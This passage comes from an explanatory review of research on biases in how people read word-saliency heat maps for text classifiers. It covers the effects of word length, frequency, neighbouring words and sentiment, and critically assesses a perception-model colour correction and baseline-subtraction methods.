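| Place of the sentence in the session | .0001 | <.0001 | .26 | <.0001 | <.0001 |
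| Sentiment of the word | .007 | – | .06 | – | – |
| Capitalization | .16 | .0005 | .43 | .04 | .71 |
| Grammatical role | .24 | <.0001 | .34 | <.0001 | <.0001 |

Jacovi and colleagues write that they also reproduced the effect of capitalization with SHAP scores, but their appendix gives a p-value of .71 for it. This may be a misprint, because the same table has at least one copying error, in the row on differences between participants, which repeats the figures from the other experiment.

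**Word length** and colour are the only factors with a clear effect in all five experiments. In the English reviews, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, they levelled off at around 15 characters, which Schuff and colleagues attribute to German's longer words and compounds.

**Sentence length** had an almost linear effect in the first two studies, with words of the same colour rated lower in longer sentences. The effect did not appear with IG scores or in either Wikipedia experiment. In the IG study, normalization may already have made the colours depend on sentence length, but that can't explain why the effect was also absent for random scores on Wikipedia. The effect of sentence length is therefore much less certain than that of word length.

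**Word position** mattered only in German, where the curve had an edf of 2.4. Schuff and colleagues included position because people viewing pictures of natural scenes tend to look at the centre, so words in the middle of a sentence might stand out. Four null results out of five are evidence against a general effect. They also mean that position bias in heat maps, where it occurs, comes mainly from the scores and not from how people read them.

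**A sentence's position in the session** also affected ratings, although it has nothing to do with the text. In the English study, ratings rose almost steadily over the 150 sentences, while in the German study they levelled off about halfway. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people start cautiously to leave room on the scale for more extreme cases. A reader who checks twenty heat maps may therefore rate the last ones higher than the first.

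### How large the effects are

Colour, which shows the saliency score, has the most influence on what readers see. In the English study, the F statistic was 729 for the score and 4.2 for word length. F measures how clearly the data exclude a flat curve, not the size of the effect, but Schuff and colleagues also describe the curve for colour as by far the widest.

In Jacovi and colleagues' plot of the first Wikipedia experiment, raising a word's score from 0.25 to 0.75 adds roughly 5 to 6.5 units of perceived importance, depending on the word's left neighbour. One rating point corresponded to between 1.6 and 2 units on average in Schuff and colleagues' studies, so this increase would be worth roughly three points on the seven-point scale.

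In the German study, a capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a rating point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.91 units, or about one point, but the standard error was large (0.96). Schuff and colleagues give the effect of word length only as a curve. If it were 0.5 units, as in the example above, a change of about 0.05 in the score would have the same effect. Word length is therefore unlikely to make a pale word look more important than a dark one, but it can matter when two words have similar colours or when someone uses the heat map to rank words with similar scores.

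### Why readers misjudge the colours

Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings with word length to the coloured area, since a longer word gets a wider box. But area can't explain why English ratings fell beyond eight characters. The fall became steeper until about the 55th sentence and then shallower again, and the researchers leave the steepening to future work. Very long words are probably scarce in short reviews, so the far end of the curve may be based on few ratings.

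The effect of word length disappeared in the third study, whose bar chart gave every word the same drawing area. This is evidence against another explanation for the rise, that readers expect long words to matter more because they are more often content words. An effect of the words' meaning should have remained in the bar chart.

A second proposed cause is *relative judgement*. No fixed colour is recognized by everyone as a 7, so people compare a word with the others in its sentence. One participant counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and said that "Absolutely" was the third darkest, "so that's why I chose 3". Relative judgement would also explain the effect of sentence length. If scores are random, a word that scores 0.8 is the darkest 64 per cent of the time in a three-word sentence, but only 11 per cent of the time in an eleven-word sentence.

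The random scores test this idea more directly than they test the effect of word length, because they shuffle a word's rank as well as its colour. In the English study, readers rated words of the same colour lower when more of the neighbouring words were darker (F = 4.4). But the German study and the first Wikipedia experiment, which also used random scores, found no significant effect of rank. Readers seem to judge words relative to their neighbours under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones.

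Participants' comments suggest that very pale colours also distort ratings. Some participants saw a very light box as having no colour and rated the word 1, although scores of 0 and 0.05 differ by the same amount as scores of 0.50 and 0.55.

The third cause is the *reader's own opinion*. In the English study, ratings were lowest for slightly positive words and rose towards both ends of the sentiment scale. People judge a review by words like "horrible" and "wonderful", so participants apparently mixed up the words the model had used with the words they would have used themselves. Psychologists call this replacement of a hard question with an easier one attribute substitution. The German results fit the same pattern, with the highest ratings going to details that a person would look at to check a fact. Expressions of time such as "today" were rated highest of any grammatical role, 1.70 units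 above punctuation, followed by numerals at 1.39.

This explanation is the least tested of the three. Nobody asked the participants to rate the words' importance without colours, which would have shown whether their own opinions predict the distortion. The participants also may not have misperceived anything. They rated how important they *thought* the word had been to the model, and a person can see a colour correctly and still distrust it. One participant rated a red full stop 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

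This kind of doubt is still a bias in how people read the heat map, but it needs a different remedy, because darkening a box won't convince someone who doesn't believe the heat map. The random scores may even have caused the doubt by putting strong colours on full stops and surnames. The weaker evidence for a sentiment effect with IG scores (p = .06) is consistent with this, although the IG study also had fewer than half as many ratings per display.

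### The uncertain role of word frequency

Word frequency had no detectable main effect in the German study or the English study with random scores once length was in the model. Readers may still have responded to frequency, since it overlaps with length. When two factors carry much of the same information, the second penalty can remove one and leave the other to explain the ratings.

Word frequency did matter in combination with length. In the English study, the interaction between them had an F of 6.6, higher than any other term except the saliency score itself. The German study also found the interaction, though it was weaker (F = 1.0, p = .005). The effect of a word's length on its rating therefore seems to depend on how common the word is. The exact relationship is hard to estimate because almost no words are both very long and very frequent, which leaves little data for parts of the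 fitted surface. Jacovi and colleagues left all such interactions out of their analysis because they made the model unstable, so the interaction has not been tested again in English.

With IG scores, frequency did have a main effect (F = 2.3, p < .0001), but Schuff and colleagues do not discuss whether rare words got higher or lower ratings. The finding is also unreliable because each word in the IG study had only one score, so the roughly 20 participants who saw its sentence in the usual heat map all saw the word in the same colour. In the two studies with random scores, each word appeared in many colours.

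That score may depend on the word's frequency, through the length of its embedding or because the classifier relies more on rare words. If rare words tend to be darker, the GAMM can separate the effects of rarity and colour only by using the few words that break the pattern. A small error in the curve for colour can then appear as an effect of frequency. The 3,000 ratings were also not fully independent, because they covered only about 150 sentences and so contained far fewer than 3,000 separate combinations of word and colour.

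The SHAP experiment also used real scores on real words, but frequency had no significant effect there (p = .64). To test whether the frequency effect comes from the readers or the scores, an experiment could show half the participants the real IG scores and the other half the same scores shuffled among the words of each sentence. Shuffling would keep the same colours overall but make them independent of the words, so any remaining frequency effect would come from the readers.

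Multiple testing is a smaller worry for this result, but it affects others. Apart from the random effects, the English model contained 38 terms: 8 curves, 28 interactions and 2 categorical factors. At a threshold of .05, about two would look significant by chance. Schuff and colleagues found 17 significant terms and report no correction for the number of tests. Dividing .05 by 38 gives a stricter threshold of .0013. Word length, sentence length, rank, place in the session and the interaction of length with frequency all meet this threshold, but the effect of the word's own sentiment (p = .0065) does not.

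### Neighbouring words

The factors so far involve each word alone or in relation to its whole sentence. Jacovi and colleagues studied the effect of the words directly beside it. In a sentence saying that a company has had its headquarters "in New York since" a certain year, a reader may rate "York" higher because "New" is shaded dark, or lower because "since" is.

They distinguished neighbours that belong to the same phrase from those that do not. Two words counted as a phrase if they met two conditions. They had to form the smallest multi-word unit in the sentence's grammatical tree, and they had to occur together unusually often, which the researchers measured by the squared correlation between the two words' occurrences and a cut-off at the top eighth. "Ice hockey" scores high on both, while "of the" is very common but is not a grammatical unit. The GAMM then got four new curves, for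 left and right neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Each curve depended on the rated word's own score and on the difference between its score and its neighbour's. The p-values were:

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | .038 | .49 |
| Left, different phrase | .002 | .37 |
| Right, same phrase | .58 | .01 |
| Right, different phrase | .049 | .06 |

With random scores, a left neighbour in the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards its own score when the rated word had a moderate score of 0.25 to 0.75. A dark "New" made "York" look more important. Jacovi and colleagues call this *assimilation*. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called *contrast*, in which a dark neighbour made the word look less important. Across all combinations of scores, the curve for left neighbours in a phrase ran from about 4.5 to 5.5 units of perceived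 importance, a range of one unit, compared with the 5 to 6.5 units for raising the word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75. The ranges for neighbours outside a phrase were smaller, about 0.6 on the left and 0.3 on the right.

With SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase, which produced assimilation for words with low scores and contrast for words with medium scores. None of the four curves is significant in both experiments. Jacovi and colleagues stress that in both experiments left and right neighbours have different effects and phrases matter. They suggest that the remaining differences between the experiments arise because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The second experiment was also smaller, and colour predicted ratings much more weakly in it (F = 19, compared with 581 in the first), probably because the SHAP scores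 did not spread evenly over the colour range.

Several choices in the analysis could have produced the pattern by accident, so the researchers repeated it for the random scores with other cut-offs and other measures of how strongly two words belong together, and got similar results. The definition of a phrase is therefore an unlikely source of error, but the repeated analysis doesn't strengthen the evidence from the p-values of .038 and .049. The two experiments support the general claim that a neighbour's colour can affect how people read a word, but they aren't yet enough to predict the direction of the effect in a new heat map.

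Jacovi and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. People who look at a whole structure tend to assimilate its parts, while people who look at details tend to contrast them, so a reader who takes "New York" as one unit might see the colour of "New" as applying to both words. This is consistent with the effect of left neighbours in the first experiment. It doesn't explain why right neighbours in a phrase had no effect in that experiment, unless reading order also matters, which the researchers consider likely.

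If readers do merge phrases, colouring words separately is partly the wrong format, and a single box for "New York" with the sum of both scores might communicate more accurately. In his dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, Schuff (2024) lists such phrase effects as a fourth kind of bias, alongside biases from the reader's own reasoning, visual perception and learning over time. The section's title, "Heatmaps Considered Harmful", goes further than the data, since ratings closely followed colour in most of these experiments.

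### Replication by other researchers

Jacovi and colleagues confirmed the word-length effect with new participants and new texts, but the two papers have the same five authors. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments between 2024 and 2026. The nearest later work on text is *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), in which people rated the usefulness of highlighted words in medical documents at no more than about 3 on a five-point scale. They found bars less helpful than coloured backgrounds, even though people generally judge lengths more accurately than shades. However, these ratings measure usefulness rather than perceived importance, and the experiment compared types of display rather than long and short words.

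*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) examines how an image saliency map's properties and display design influence people's judgement of whether the map captures a given object. Images have no counterpart to word length or frequency, so the evidence for those two factors still comes from one research group's studies of lay readers of English and German. It is not known whether developers who work with heat maps every day make the same errors.

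## Adjusting the displayed scores with a model of readers' perception

Software can use a model of readers' perception to choose the colour that should give readers the intended impression of each word. Schuff and colleagues' correction uses the GAMM they had fitted to the English ratings to estimate whether readers will over- or underrate each word, then lightens or darkens the box behind the word to compensate. This corrects only for bias in how readers perceive the scores, so if the attribution method gave a word the wrong score, the correction starts from that score.

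### Predicted bias

Let $u(s, x)$ be the perceived importance that the GAMM predicts for a word with score $s$ and properties $x$. The properties include the word's length, frequency and sentiment, the rank of its score in the sentence, and the sentence's place in the session. Since nobody knows what the correct perception would be, Schuff and colleagues compare the prediction with one for the same score in a fixed *reference context*, $x_{\text{ref}}$:

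$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

A positive $b$ means that readers over-perceive the word relative to the reference context, and a negative $b$ means that they under-perceive it.

Suppose that only length matters, that $u = 10s + 0.2(\text{length} - 5)$, and that the reference length is 5. Two words each have a raw score of 0.50.

| | 2 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
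| Predicted importance | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Predicted importance in the reference context | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bias | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Corrected score | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Predicted importance after correction | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the cut points from the English study, the most likely rating is 4 for the short word and 5 for the long one, although their scores are identical. After the correction it is 4 for both.

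### The algorithm, step by step

In the toy model, one can solve for the corrected scores directly. The real GAMM has curves and interactions, so the software searches in small steps:

1. Start with the raw scores as the corrected scores.
2. Take the first word and predict its perceived importance from its current corrected score and its properties.
3. Predict the perceived importance of its *raw* score in the reference context.
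4. Subtract the second prediction from the first to get the bias.
5. Lower the corrected score by one step if the bias is positive, and raise it by one step if the bias is negative.
6. If the result is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
7. Do the same for the other words in turn, then start again with a smaller step, for a fixed number of passes.

Only the sign of the bias affects the update. The size of the step depends on the pass. In pass $k$ of $n$, with a starting step of $\alpha$, it is

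$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^2$$

With a starting step of 0.05 and ten passes, the short word's score rises to 0.55 in the first pass, overshoots to 0.59 in the second and drops back to 0.56 in the third. It ends within 0.002 of the target. The steps in this example add up to 0.19, so the software cannot move a score further than that, even when correcting the bias would require it.

Because of the GAMM's random effects, each prediction has to specify a participant and a sentence. Picking just one of each would introduce an arbitrary bias, so in steps 2 and 3 Schuff and colleagues average the predictions over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 participants and 150 sentences in the English study.

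The averaging matters less than the number of combinations suggests. A participant who rates everything high raises both predictions by the same amount, so the personal intercept cancels in the subtraction. The personal slope matters once the corrected score differs from the raw one. If a reader's perceived importance rises by 15 units over the full range of scores instead of 10, the short word's corrected score should be only 0.54, and the average correction of 0.56 would leave a bias of +0.3 for this reader.

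Schuff and colleagues suggest handling biases that come from a reader's own beliefs by estimating each reader's intercept and slope while they use the heat maps. However, correcting for a reader who gives too much weight to words like "horrible" would require a sentiment curve for that reader, which this GAMM does not have.

### Why the words affect each other

Changing one word's score can change the rank of every other word in the sentence, and rank is one of the properties the GAMM uses. The software therefore can't stop after correcting each word separately.

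We can see the effect in the toy model by subtracting 0.4 from the perceived importance of any word that is not the darkest in its sentence, assuming the reference word is the darkest. The example sentence has two words, a short one of 2 characters and a long one of 8.

| | Short word | Long word |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Bias before correction | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Score if corrected separately | 0.58 | 0.46 |
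| Bias left after separate correction | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Score if corrected together | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Bias left after joint correction | 0 | 0 |

The separate corrections assume that the long word stays the darkest. But they darken the short word enough to change the ranking, so the short word loses its penalty and the long word gets one. Repeated passes account for this change because each prediction uses the current ranks.

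Sometimes no pair of scores removes both biases. Suppose both words have 5 characters and a raw score of 0.50. The lighter word gets the penalty, so its score must be raised to 0.54 to compensate. That makes it the darker word, and the other word then needs a score of 0.54. The two words would keep switching places indefinitely. Shrinking the adjustment at each step makes the process settle, but may leave some bias.

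### Equal scores in unequal colours

In the first toy example, the classifier relied equally on both words, but the corrected heat map shows one at 0.56 and the other at 0.44. The correction makes the displayed scores less numerically accurate so that readers will, according to the perception model, see the two words as equally important. It can even reverse the order of two words, as in the second example, where the word with the lower raw score is shown darker.

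Corrected scores also violate completeness, so developers who use scores to compare classifiers or list influential words should keep the raw ones. A heat map with corrected colours would need a warning beside any colour scale, because a reader who matched the colours to the scale accurately would get the wrong scores.

### The reference context

The choice of reference context affects how dark the whole heat map becomes. Schuff and colleagues give the example of an eight-character word in a one-word sentence, for which the GAMM predicts very high perceived importance. If this were the reference, almost every real word would seem under-perceived, and the correction would darken them.

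They wanted a more neutral reference. They drew 10,001 random contexts from the ranges of values in their data, with each property drawn separately, and predicted the importance of a score of 0.5 in each. They then took the context with the median prediction:

| Property | Value in the reference context |
|---|---|
| Word length | 24.6 characters |
| Sentence length | 4.1 words |
| Relative word frequency | 0.04 |
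| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.78 |
| Rank of the score divided by sentence length | 0.11 |
| Position in the sentence | 1.08 |
| Place of the sentence in the session | 129.7 of 150 |
| Capitalization | First letter |
| Grammatical role | "Flat", a label used for parts of names, for example |

Schuff and colleagues point out that fractional values are harmless, since the context is only an arbitrary but neutral point of comparison. That is reasonable for a sentence length of 4.1. But the word length of 24.6 lies outside the fitted data, because they had removed all words of 20 or more characters before fitting the GAMM. The random contexts still covered word lengths from 1 to 37. If they drew these lengths evenly, about half of the candidates were longer than any word in the fitted data, and the median depended on them too.

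Other values in the table don't fit together. In a sentence of 4.1 words, even the darkest word has a normalized rank of about 0.24, and a rank of 0.11 would require a sentence of nine words. If the frequency of 0.04 is a share of all words in the corpus, one word in 25 is the reference word, which is plausible for "the" but not for a word of 25 letters. The combination of length and frequency had a strong effect in the English study, and there are no data for the combination used in the reference context.

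Outside the range of the data, the GAMM's predictions depend on how the software extends its curves. Suppose the length curve is falling by 0.05 units per character at 19 characters and continues at that rate, so that it falls another 0.28 units by 24.6 characters. If real readers' ratings levelled off instead, the prediction for the reference context would be 0.28 too low. In the toy model, every corrected score would then be 0.028 too low. Such an error shifts the whole heat map but mostly preserves the differences between words.

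An error in how the effect of colour varies with length would be more serious. The English study found such an interaction (F = 2.3, p = .0001), so it also affects the prediction for 24.6 characters. Suppose perceived importance at score $s$ is $8s + 1$ in the reference context and $10s$ for an ordinary word of 5 characters. The two agree at a score of 0.5, the only score used in the selection procedure, so the procedure would not detect the error. But the correction would raise a score of 0.10 to 0.18, lower one of 0.90 to 0.82, and tint a word with a score of 0. New readers gave higher ratings at the pale end of the scale when they saw corrected colours, which is compatible with this error but could have other causes.

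The correction also adjusts for the other properties relative to the reference context. Ratings in the English study rose over the session, so, other things being equal, a word in the 10th sentence gets a darker colour than it would in the 130th. The same heat map can therefore look different depending on when a person sees it. This makes sense in an experiment with a fixed number of sentences but is harder to justify in everyday use.

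A safer procedure would take candidates only from the words that participants had rated, so that each candidate is a possible combination of properties within the range of the data. Developers could also compare the candidates at several scores instead of only at 0.5.

### Predicted bias removed in the published examples

Schuff and colleagues illustrate the correction with short reviews and report the percentage of the initial bias that it removed from each. It removed 76.3 per cent for "Rubbish", the lowest figure, 80.7 per cent for "They are especially rude to women." and 84.3 per cent for "I remain unhappy." It removed 100 per cent for several reviews, including "Horrible service." and "Just ask American Express".

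In the example "many thanks 2scompany ...", the GAMM predicts that readers will overrate "thanks" and underrate everything else, especially the dots. Over 100 passes, the correction lightens "thanks" and darkens the rest until almost no predicted bias remains.

The remaining bias in "Rubbish" may come from the limits of the colour range. It can't come from changing ranks, because the sentence has only one word. In the toy model, a word of 2 characters with a raw score of 0.98 would need a corrected score of 1.04. The software has to stop at 1, so it removes only a third of the bias. If a heat map divides all scores by the largest, the top word starts at 1 and the correction can't darken it. Some bias could also remain because the correction takes too few steps, or because predicted importance stops rising steadily near a score of 1 on the GAMM's colour curve.

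These percentages are estimates from the GAMM and provide no evidence about readers. The software chooses colours to reduce the bias that $u$ predicts, then uses the same $u$ to calculate how much bias remains. A high percentage shows that the search reduced the predicted bias, whether or not the predictions are right.

Suppose the effect of length on real readers is half as strong as in the toy model, with a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The raw colours then produce biases of −0.3 and +0.3, and the corrected scores of 0.56 and 0.44 produce biases of +0.3 and −0.3. The correction removes 100 per cent of the bias according to the toy model, but the real biases stay the same size and change direction. If length had no effect on readers, the correction would create biases of 0.6.

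This is a realistic concern, because several effects in the GAMM, such as sentence length, did not appear in every experiment. The GAMM also has no term for the colours of neighbouring words, which Jacovi and colleagues later found to affect ratings. When the correction darkens one word and lightens the next, it may introduce a distortion that the percentages do not reflect.

### Subtracting the score expected from length and frequency

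A more general device needs no readers, because it tries to remove a bias in the score. One regresses the raw scores from many texts on word length $L$ and frequency $q$, and then subtracts from each word the score expected for its length and frequency:

$$s'_w = s_w - \hat{s}(L_w, q_w)$$

The result is how far a word's score lies above or below that of comparable words. If the attribution method wrongly adds 0.05 for every extra letter, the subtraction removes this bias. But if the classifier does rely more on long or rare words, the subtraction also removes the part of the score that reflects this.

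The review "the movie is fascinating" from the first section demonstrates this. Its raw scores are correct by construction, so there is nothing to repair. A regression on length alone gives the following:

| Word | Letters | Raw score | Expected score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| movie | 5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.42 |
| is | 2 | 0 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| fascinating | 11 | 2.6 | 2.46 | 0.14 |

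The word "is", which the classifier discarded, now has the highest score. The score for "fascinating" has fallen from 2.6 to nearly zero, because the regression attributes the word's contribution to its length.

Four words are too few for a regression, but more data would not solve the problem. Suppose that scores in a large collection rise by 0.05 per letter, of which 0.03 reflects the classifier's use of the words and 0.02 is bias. On average, a word of 11 letters then scores 0.30 higher than one of 5, and 0.18 of that difference is real. Subtracting the full 0.05 per letter removes the whole difference, so an error of 0.12 in favour of the long word becomes an error of 0.18 against it. The correct adjustment is to subtract 0.02 per letter, but we cannot work out that number from the raw scores alone.

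It is also hard to subtract the effect of length without removing some of the effect of frequency. In the eye-tracking study *Individual corpora predict fast memory retrieval during reading* (2020), word length correlated at −0.68 and −0.71 with two measures of frequency. With a correlation of −0.7, regressing the scores on length alone would remove about half of the variance that frequency produces, even if length had no effect on the scores.

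*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives an example of word frequency being mixed with meaning. It studied ten reward models, which rate answers by how much people would like them. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave frequent words significantly higher ratings, but this may be because positive words are more common in English. With sentiment held constant, the effect was significant in only two of the ten models for "best", though it was still significant in eight for "worst". These ratings are model outputs, not attributions, but subtracting a frequency effect from the "best" ratings would probably have removed some of the effect of positive meaning.

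### Subtraction through the baseline

With IG, changing the baseline can give a similar result. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies attribution to a BERT model that reads patient records as sequences of tokens. Demographic tokens are always in fixed positions at the start, and the researchers suspected that this made the model overemphasize them. For each demographic category, they used the average embedding of its tokens as the baseline.

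In a linear model, this is exactly the same as subtracting an expected score. With a weight vector $w$ and an average embedding $\bar{x}$ for the category,

$$w \cdot (x_i - \bar{x}) = w \cdot x_i - w \cdot \bar{x}$$

The last term is the average score that the category's tokens would get with a zero baseline. For a review classifier, one could likewise use the average embedding of words with similar length and frequency as the baseline. The scores would still satisfy completeness relative to the new baseline, but they would instead compare "fascinating" with a typical long, rare word. If a model does overemphasize demographic tokens, their high scores are accurate, and the new baseline hides part of what the model does.

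### Evidence from attention scores

No published study appears to have corrected word saliency scores for text classifiers by subtracting the score expected from a word's length or frequency. The nearest tests come from document search, where some systems rank documents by how much attention they receive from a language model as it processes a query. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) introduced a correction for the attention that goes to punctuation and other meaningless tokens. The system runs the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtracts each token's second score from its first. *Found in the Middle* (2024) similarly subtracts the attention that a dummy document receives in the same position.

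Both methods estimate the expected score from an input that should contain no relevant information, instead of fitting it to the real scores. This works only if the input really contains none, as Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* when they added instructions to the query. On one benchmark, the instructions describe the user and what they need to know. The usual "N/A" run keeps these instructions, so the model already pays more attention to relevant documents in that run, and subtracting its scores removes part of the signal.

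The table gives their results in nDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its top ten documents, where 1 is the best score. In ExcluIR, a benchmark whose queries exclude certain content, all queries share one short instruction.

| Model and benchmark | No subtraction | "N/A" with instruction | "N/A" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, personal instructions | 0.578 | 0.275 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-4B, personal instructions | 0.422 | 0.103 | 0.494 |
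| Llama-3.1-8B, personal instructions | 0.677 | 0.228 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-4B, ExcluIR | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.293 |

With personal instructions, the usual subtraction made all three models much worse than no correction, while subtracting scores from a run without the instruction improved them. On ExcluIR, the result for Qwen was the reverse. A shared instruction gives little information about which document is relevant, so its effect on attention is mostly bias, and the subtraction should include it. These are attention scores for whole documents, so the numbers do not apply to word saliency, but the risk of removing signal is the same.

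Scaling scores by frequency also risks hiding common words that matter. To rank search results, *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the attention score of each document token that also occurs in the query by a weight that falls with the number of candidate documents containing it. With 99 candidates, the weight is 0.85 for a token found in one document, 0.50 for a token found in nine, and 0 for a token found in all of them. Together with a second adjustment, this improved average ranking quality from 46.5 to 47.3 on a scale of 100 for a small Llama model. The weighting suits search because a word found in every document doesn't help to choose between them. But "not" can reverse the verdict of a film review no matter how many other reviews contain it, and a weight near zero would hide that effect.

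A randomly labelled classifier like those of Kamp and colleagues could be the counterpart of an "N/A" query for saliency scores, although they did not try such a subtraction. Using ordinary texts instead of their artificial sequences, one could estimate the average score for each word length and frequency when there is no real task. However, the classifiers' preferences varied between random seeds, so an average over many of them might not fit the one a developer wants to explain. A classifier that has learned nothing may also produce much smaller scores than a working one, in which case the developer would have to decide how to rescale them.

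Karypis and colleagues handle a similar uncertainty by subtracting only a fraction of the instruction's effect. They choose the fraction using a small set of queries whose relevant documents they know. Developers rarely know how much each word in a review truly contributes, but they know the decisive token in a classifier with planted tokens. They could plant short and long tokens, or frequent and rare ones, and choose the fraction at which the planted token most often ranks highest.

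## Testing corrected scores against raw scores

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues showed the corrected colours to 60 people who had not taken part in their first study. Each person rated words in 150 review sentences, with 50 shown as a raw heat map, 50 as a corrected heat map and 50 as a bar chart. All three displays were based on IG scores for the same sentiment classifier, so the comparison tests for bias in how people read the scores. It does not test whether the scores were right about the classifier, which other researchers have tested by planting cues in the training data.

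### Three displays for the same readers

The researchers balanced the order of the displays across participants and kept the sentence order fixed. Differences between the displays therefore can't come from some people rating everything high or from one display getting easier sentences.

The bar chart gives each word a bar in a drawing area that is separate from the text and the same size for all words. Schuff and colleagues expected two advantages. Long words would no longer get a larger coloured area, and readers would have less reason to judge a word by its neighbours, because the top and bottom of the area mark 1 and 0.

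The displays changed the overall level of the ratings. Compared with the raw heat map, the corrected colours raised perceived importance by 1.11 units and the bars lowered it by 0.60. The study's cut points are 1.57 units apart on average, so these shifts equal about 0.7 and 0.4 rating points. Neither shift is an error in itself, since there is no correct level.

The results for individual factors show more about bias. The table gives the edf of each effect, with the p-value in brackets. An edf near 0 means no detectable effect.

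| Factor | Raw heat map | Corrected heat map | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 1.77 (<.0001) | 2.36 (.02) | 0.0009 (.38) |
| Word frequency | 1.81 (<.0001) | 2.89 (<.0001) | 1.74 (<.0001) |
| Sentence length | 0.0005 (.23) | 2.40 (<.0001) | 0.0004 (.90) |
| Place of the sentence in the session | 1.48 (.26) | 0.0009 (.64) | 1.70 (.03) |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | 0.93 (.0002) | 4.19 (<.0001) | 0.98 (<.0001) |
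| Sentiment of the word | 1.08 (.06) | 1.70 (.002) | 1.00 (.051) |
| Word position | 0.0004 (.98) | 0.0005 (.96) | 1.30 (.02) |
| Capitalization | 0.0009 (.43) | 1.06 (.02) | 0.0003 (.45) |
| Grammatical role | 0.006 (.34) | 1.47 (.20) | 0.001 (.58) |

Word length still had an effect after the correction. Schuff and colleagues call the new curve different from the old one but equally distorting. They count the flat curve for the sentence's place in the session as a success, but the drift over the session was not significant in the raw heat map either, so there may have been little to remove.

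The bars eliminated the effect of word length but not that of word frequency. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce the effect of rank, but it was statistically clearer with bars (F = 6.6) than in the raw heat map (F = 2.1). Readers apparently still compared words with each other, and side-by-side bars may make this easier.

At the usual threshold of .05, three of the nine factors affected ratings of the raw heat map, four affected the bar chart and six affected the corrected heat map. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and with 27 tests, one or two would be significant by chance. Still, they are no evidence that the correction reduced bias in general.

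The order of the displays also affected ratings of the raw heat map (p = .004) and especially the corrected one (p < .0001), but not the bars (p = .56). The GAMM includes a term for this effect, but people who see only one kind of display may read it differently from the participants in this study.

### Why the predicted improvement did not appear

The GAMM predicts that the correction removes 76 to 100 per cent of the bias in the published examples. If this held for new readers, the curves in the corrected column would be nearly flat.

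Whether the researchers find a length bias in the corrected display depends on which score they use in the analysis. In the toy model from the previous section, a short and a long word both have a raw score of 0.50. The correction displays the short word at 0.56 and the long word at 0.44, and readers then see them as equally important. If the researchers use the raw scores, they find equal ratings for equal scores, and so no effect of length. If they use the displayed scores, they find that the long word gets the same rating with a paler colour, and they report the old length bias even though the correction worked perfectly.

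Schuff and colleagues do not state which score they used. The results suggest they used the raw score. If they had used the displayed colour, it would already have accounted for any darkening of the boxes, and ratings would have had little reason to rise by 1.11 units at equal colours. If they did use the displayed colour, the study can't show whether the correction worked.

Assuming they used the raw score, a likely cause of the failure is that the GAMM was fitted to random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, while many real IG scores are probably close to zero. The correction must then rely heavily on the GAMM's predictions for pale colours, where a small increase can make an apparently white box visibly coloured. In the third study, the corrected colours did raise ratings at the low end of the scale.

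Sentence length provides the best evidence that the GAMM's predictions did not transfer. The correction darkens words in long sentences because readers in the first study rated those words lower, but readers of the raw heat map in the third study showed no such tendency. Correcting for an effect that wasn't there may explain why sentence length strongly affected ratings of the corrected display (F = 22). If so, those ratings should rise with sentence length.

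Capitalization may be a similar case. It had no significant effect in the first study (p = .16), but the penalty that flattens weak curves in the GAMM does not apply to categorical variables such as capitalization. The correction therefore adjusted colours using uncertain estimates of capitalization's effect, and new readers responded to those colours.

*New participants* are a less convincing explanation. A correction based on average readers leaves errors for individuals, but averages over 50 and 60 people from similar crowds should not differ much. The word-length effect in the raw heat map was also about as clear in the third study as in the first (F = 4.2 in both), so the new readers evidently had a length bias that needed correcting.

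The *extreme reference context*, which uses a word of 24.6 characters, can explain the higher overall level but not the new word-length effect. All words with the same raw score have the same target importance, so a target that is too high makes both long and short words too dark.

Some of the reference values would raise the target. The reference word has a strongly negative sentiment, is in a sentence of about four words and appears late in the session, and in the first study each of these was associated with higher ratings. Most words in a review are more neutral, so the correction would tend to darken them.

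There is one exception, which occurs when a corrected score would exceed the maximum of 1. Suppose the target in the toy model is 2 units too high. A 2-character word and an 8-character word, both with a raw score of 0.90, would need displayed scores of 1.16 and 1.04 to reach the target of 11. The software caps both at 1, so readers see importances of 9.4 and 10.6, and the whole length bias of 1.2 remains. An extreme reference context could therefore leave some length bias among dark words, but probably not among pale ones.

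A further experiment could separate these causes by showing new readers raw and corrected colours for random scores. If the correction worked there, the main problem would be the change to IG scores, and if it failed, the problem would be the GAMM or the search procedure. Repeating the IG comparison with an ordinary word as the reference would also show how much of the rise in ratings came from the reference context.

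### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve for word length means that ratings no longer depend on length on average, but not that readers understand the scores. If every participant answered 4 to every question, all the curves would be flat, including the one for the score itself.

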